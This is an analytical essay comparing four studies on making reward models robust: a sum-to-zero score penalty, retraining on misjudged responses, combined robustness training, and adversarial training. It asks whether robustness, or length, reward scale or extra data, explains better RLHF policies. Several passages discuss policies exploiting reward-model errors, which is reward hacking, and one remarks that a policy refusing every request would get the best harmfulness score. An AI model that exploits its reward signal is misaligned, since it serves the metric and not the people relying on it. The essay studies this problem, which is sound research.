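Retraining a reward model to be robust shows whether the retraining changes the policy, but not whether the smaller accuracy drop caused the change. Suppose a developer puts a spelling corrector in front of a reward model. The accuracy drop under typos falls to almost zero, while the scores of correctly spelled text stay the same. If the training prompts contain no typos and the policy makes none, the policy will turn out the same. An accuracy drop therefore can't harm a policy by itself. It can only be a sign of another problem, such as reliance on surface features, that also distorts the scores of the policy's own responses.

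Robustness training usually aims at that underlying cause, but it can also change the reward model's accuracy on original pairs, the spread of its scores, its preference for long responses and the amount of data it learns from. If the policy improves, any of these changes could be the reason.

### A penalty on the average score

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, start from a weakness of Bradley-Terry training. The training loss keeps falling as the reward margin grows, so training pushes scores further apart even on pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly. They argue that this makes the model overconfident and less reliable on new inputs. Their remedy is to add a penalty, called batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation:

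loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ × (average of all scores in the batch)²

A batch is the group of pairs used in one training step, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a batch has two pairs, with scores of 1.5 and 0.3 for the first and 4.5 and 1.7 for the second, the average score is 2.0, so the penalty is 4λ. Lowering every score by 2.0 removes the penalty without changing either margin.

The formula therefore mainly fixes the overall level of the scores, which Bradley-Terry training leaves undetermined. It limits extreme scores only indirectly, because a prompt whose responses both score very high shifts the average of its batch. Scores of 50 and −50 would cancel out and receive no penalty. Hong and colleagues describe a stronger effect, where the penalty pulls each score towards zero in proportion to its size. That would follow from penalising the average squared score instead of the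 squared average. Whichever version they used, the internal values behind the scores varied less after training with the penalty.

They tested generalisation in four ways, with ArmoRM as the ground truth. The table shows the results for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reward models that they later used to train policies.

| Prompts | Source of the responses | Measure | Standard | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
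| Seen in training | Same 17 language models as in training | Accuracy | 85.0% | 85.4% |
| New | Same 17 language models | Kendall correlation | 0.705 | 0.720 |
| Seen in training | Four other language models | Kendall correlation | 0.592 | 0.599 |
| New | Four other language models | Kendall correlation | 0.587 | 0.611 |

The penalty improved the results of all four tests, none of which perturbs an input. It made the reward models somewhat better overall but not clearly less sensitive to unfamiliar responses. On new prompts, switching to responses from other language models lowered the correlation by 0.118 for the standard reward model and by 0.110 for the penalised one. For the three other base models in the full results, the two drops differed by 0.01 or less, and the penalised model's drop was slightly larger in two cases.

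RM-Bench comes closer to measuring an accuracy drop. Both responses in its "normal" pairs have the same style, while in its "hard" pairs the worse response has the more elaborate style, with more detail or Markdown formatting. The difference in accuracy between the two shows how much more often the reward model prefers the worse response when style is misleading. The next table gives this difference for two 8-billion-parameter reward models and the results of the policies trained on them.

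| Measure | Standard | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench accuracy, overall | 70.1% | 70.2% |
| Accuracy on normal pairs | 74.0% | 73.5% |
| Accuracy on hard pairs | 47.8% | 52.1% |
| Drop caused by style (points) | 26.2 | 21.4 |
| Policy's AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | 8.41% | 9.02% |
| Policy's average response length | 2,180 | 1,337 |

The abstract reports a 7% increase in win rate and 40% shorter responses. The 7% is a relative increase over the policy trained on the standard reward model, a difference of 0.61 percentage points, or about five of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. The 40% is a comparison with the policy before reinforcement learning, whose responses had an average length of 2,247. Responses were 39% shorter than those of the policy trained on the standard reward model.

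The change in length is therefore much clearer than the change in quality. It also fits the RM-Bench results, since a policy should produce fewer elaborate responses if its reward model scores them less highly. The policy before reinforcement learning had a win rate of 2.59%, so nearly all of the improvement came from training with a reward model, regardless of which of the two was used.

Hong and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on each of the two Qwen reward models and tracked each policy's ArmoRM score. The score kept rising with the penalised reward model but levelled off in the second half of training with the standard one. This is better evidence of a benefit than the AlpacaEval result, but ArmoRM, the ground truth here, also labelled the reward models' training data.

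### Adding responses that the reward model misjudges

In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) use a reward model to help find responses that it scores wrongly. They add these responses to the training data with the correct preference and train a new reward model from scratch. They use two datasets about harmful requests, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data and PKU BeaverTails.

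Their robustness metric is a relative accuracy drop:

(accuracy on original pairs − accuracy on perturbed pairs) / accuracy on original pairs

A fall in accuracy from 68% to 34% would count as a 50% drop. They perturb only the preferred response, which can reveal biases that changing both would hide.

| Measure | Original reward model | Retrained reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs, Helpful-Harmless | 42,537 | 46,790 |
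| Training pairs, BeaverTails | 73,907 | 81,297 |
| Original accuracy, Helpful-Harmless | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Original accuracy, BeaverTails | 68.8% | 67.0% |
| Robustness | Baseline | 35% to 45% better on average |
| Harmfulness of the resulting policies | Baseline | Slightly lower |

The four perturbations add unnecessary length, capitalise harmful words, repeat harmful phrases or misspell harmful words. Pathmanathan and Huang plot the result for each one but don't give the numbers. Robustness improved on average, and the exception they mention is capitalisation, where it got slightly worse. Each test used only 512 pairs, so the losses in original accuracy are within the margin of error.

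A Gemini model rated responses as slightly less harmful when the retrained reward model was used, whether with best-of-16 sampling, PPO or DPO. Readability hardly changed. With PPO, the policy's responses to the same prompt became slightly more varied in wording but slightly less varied in meaning. With DPO, both kinds of variety fell slightly. The harmfulness rating is a narrow measure of quality, because a policy that refused every request would get the best possible score.

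It is also unclear whether robustness to these perturbations caused the improvement. Pathmanathan and Huang respond to the worry that a reward model that tolerates misspellings might teach the policy to misspell by arguing that training keeps the policy close to a starting model that rarely produces such text. But if the policy rarely produces such text, robustness to it can't have helped much. They credit the improvement to removing accidental associations that the original reward model had learned, and support this mainly with examples.

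The reward model's accuracy depends heavily on how the added responses are used in training. Fine-tuning the existing BeaverTails reward model on the added responses alone reduced its original accuracy to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

### More robustness without a better policy

If robustness drives the improvement, more robustness should improve the policy further. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) comes closest to testing this. It tested a combination of several kinds of robustness training at medium and high strength.

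At medium strength, the average number of small edits needed to make a rejected response score higher than the preferred one rose from 98 to 276 in one test of a 3-billion-parameter reward model. The model's average accuracy on original pairs fell only slightly, from 63.3% to 62.9%. The policy comparisons in the next table used 8-billion-parameter reward models trained with the same strength settings. A Gemini model judged the policies on 1,774 prompts, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

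| Policies compared | KL penalty 0.01 | KL penalty 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Medium strength against ordinary | 46.3% won, 42.6% lost | 46.1% won, 39.9% lost |
| High strength against ordinary | 46.5% won, 42.5% lost | 45.8% won, 38.9% lost |
| Medium strength against high strength | 45.6% won, 43.4% lost | 42.1% won, 43.2% lost |

Both robust reward models led to better policies than the ordinary one, and all four differences are statistically significant. Excluding ties, the policies trained on the robust reward models won 52% to 54% of comparisons. The policies from the medium and high strengths did not differ significantly.

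The reward model trained at high strength had a worse validation loss than the ordinary one but produced a better policy, so higher accuracy on original inputs can't explain the benefit. This supports Tamber and colleagues' view that robustness has benefits that ordinary accuracy doesn't capture. However, their significance tests cover variation between prompts, not between training runs. The four wins over the ordinary reward model also involve only two ordinary policies, both trained on the same reward model. If that reward model happened to be poor, all four results would overstate the benefit.

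Tamber and colleagues also tried the paraphrase training that Wu and colleagues used. Increasing its strength barely improved robustness to small edits, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.14. Evidently, one kind of robustness training can reduce the accuracy drop under some perturbations but barely change it under others.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, found clearer evidence that a reward model's robustness is separate from how good the best policy trained on it can be. They added about 1,000 misjudged responses to a reward model's training data and repeated the process. After two rounds, their method for finding such responses no longer worked on the new reward model. The reward model's RewardBench accuracy rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%.

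In the experiments with a simulated ground truth, the robust reward model improved the best policy only slightly. Its larger benefit was keeping training stable for longer. With real preference data, the policy kept improving on its starting version for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. A developer who trains for a fixed number of steps could gain a lot from this, but one who can tell when quality starts to fall, and stops there, would gain little.

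If robustness mainly delays the point at which a policy starts to exploit the reward model's errors, accuracy drops might predict the policy's quality at the end of a long run but not at its best checkpoint. Bukharin and colleagues regard the time until this exploitation begins as the only known reliable measure of a reward model's robustness. On that view, one measures robustness by training a policy, and a test on fixed pairs, which takes little compute, is useful only if its results agree with that measure.

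Policy performance was best with around 1,000 added misjudged responses and got worse with more, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in the added data. A third round of training brought almost no further gain. Two rounds tripled the compute for the whole process, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours.

### Length, reward scale and extra data

Each of the four studies measures robustness and policy quality differently, so we can't tell whether the study with the largest gain in robustness also had the largest improvement in policy quality. We can still check how well other explanations fit each study.

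**Length** is a serious alternative explanation for Hong and colleagues' results, since the penalty changed response length far more than win rate. AlpacaEval's adjustment is meant to remove the judge's preference for long responses, but a 0.61-point difference could easily depend on how well the adjustment works. Tamber and colleagues describe no adjustment for length.

Reward scale could have affected Hong and colleagues' results because they used the same KL penalty for both reward models. In their 8-billion-parameter experiment, the policy's average reward ranged over roughly six points with the standard reward model and two with the penalised one. Smaller reward differences act like a stronger KL penalty and can also slow learning. But scale alone can't explain why responses became much shorter with the penalised reward model, because a stronger KL penalty would keep them close to their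 starting length. Tamber and colleagues put all rewards on a common scale before training, and Pathmanathan and Huang's best-of-16 and DPO results depend only on the order of the scores.

Extra data can't explain Hong and colleagues' results, because the penalty adds none. Pathmanathan and Huang retrained their reward models on 10% more pairs, so a fair control would add the same number of ordinary pairs. Bukharin and colleagues included a partial control that at least doubled the dataset by adding responses from other prompts. It performed well, but training was less stable than with the much smaller set of misjudged responses. The content of the added data therefore seems to matter more than the amount.

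Hong and colleagues have already trained reward models that would allow a sharper test. They varied the strength of the penalty in their 8-billion-parameter reward models:

| Penalty strength, λ | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on normal pairs | Drop caused by style (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 74.0% | 26.2 |
| 0.0001 | 69.9% | 74.3% | 26.4 |
| 0.001 | 70.2% | 73.5% | 21.4 |
| 0.01 | 70.0% | 72.5% | 16.8 |

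Overall accuracy is almost constant, while the drop caused by style shrinks by more than a third. Hong and colleagues trained a policy on only one of the three penalised versions, the one with λ = 0.001. Training policies on all four reward models, with rewards on a common scale and several runs for each, would show whether policy quality rises steadily as the drop shrinks. It wouldn't prove that the smaller drop caused any improvement, because accuracy on "easy" pairs, where the better response has the more elaborate style, also falls, from 88.4% to 81.9%. The reward model with λ = 0 is also a public model from Skywork's developers, so its training may have differed in other ways.
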